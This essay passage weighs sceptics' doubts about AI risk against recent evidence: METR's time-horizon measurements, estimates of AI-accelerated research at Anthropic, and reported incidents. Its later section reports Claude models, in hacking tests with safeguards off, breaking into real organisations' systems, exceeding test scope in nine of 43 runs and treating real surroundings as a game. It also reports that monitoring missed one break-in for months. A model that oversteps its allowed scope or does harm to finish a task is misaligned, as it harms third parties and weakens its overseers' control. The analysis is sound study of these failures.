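Language models have weakened doubts about capability more than the sceptics' other doubts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's "time horizon". In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the length of task doubling every four months, and the new version, which adds much longer tasks, shows some capabilities still growing exponentially. Models still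 fail half of the tasks as long as their time horizon, but nobody can now reasonably dismiss them as toys that produce plausible sentences.

Progress is clearest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and the models do less well where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A sceptic can still say that AI lacks judgement in such work, but this is a much narrower claim than the old one, and it may not hold for the next generation of models.

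METR has also studied the step in the classic argument where AI speeds up the development of better AI. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who expects disaster if this continues, adds that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

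This makes it hard to call self-improvement science fiction. It doesn't refute Christiano, who doubted that there would be sudden, unforeseen leaps. A doubling that outside evaluators are watching is rapid, but people had anticipated it and it hasn't been sudden. The time that Christiano's gradual picture seemed to allow may still be short.

Doubts about company claims are easier to defend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and reveal that it had relied on redacted material. This freedom makes its estimate more credible than a company's own announcement, but readers still have to take much of it on trust.

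### How the models behave

Tests that went wrong provide some of the most useful evidence about how models behave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. According to its test instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking.

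Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. A few days earlier, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models that the company said it had described before: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

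These cases are evidence against the sceptic's claim in 2015 that the argument was all theory. They also count against the well-meaning stranger's expectation that a clever machine would see what matters and act on it, since these models could write at length about right and wrong and still did damage to finish an exercise. But people had given the models their tasks, so the cases don't show AI developing aims of its own. They also don't show whether a model would resist being switched off.

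The incidents fit nostalgebraist's account well. Developers constantly put models into invented situations, which gives a model grounds to treat a real one as a game. In June 2025 nostalgebraist had suggested teaching models to "treat every situation as real because it might be", and Claude failed to do this in the incidents.

But a mistaken belief about the internet can't explain everything. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

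That is about one run in five. A search of roughly 481 million of Anthropic's transcripts found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. Neither figure shows how often a model would do such things in ordinary use, because the institute's runs came from a hacking test with the safeguards off, and in most of the transcripts Anthropic searched, Claude probably had no chance to reach the internet.

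The search is more directly relevant to MIRI's prediction that people will not notice a failure in time to fix it. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four break-ins. That break-in happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR.
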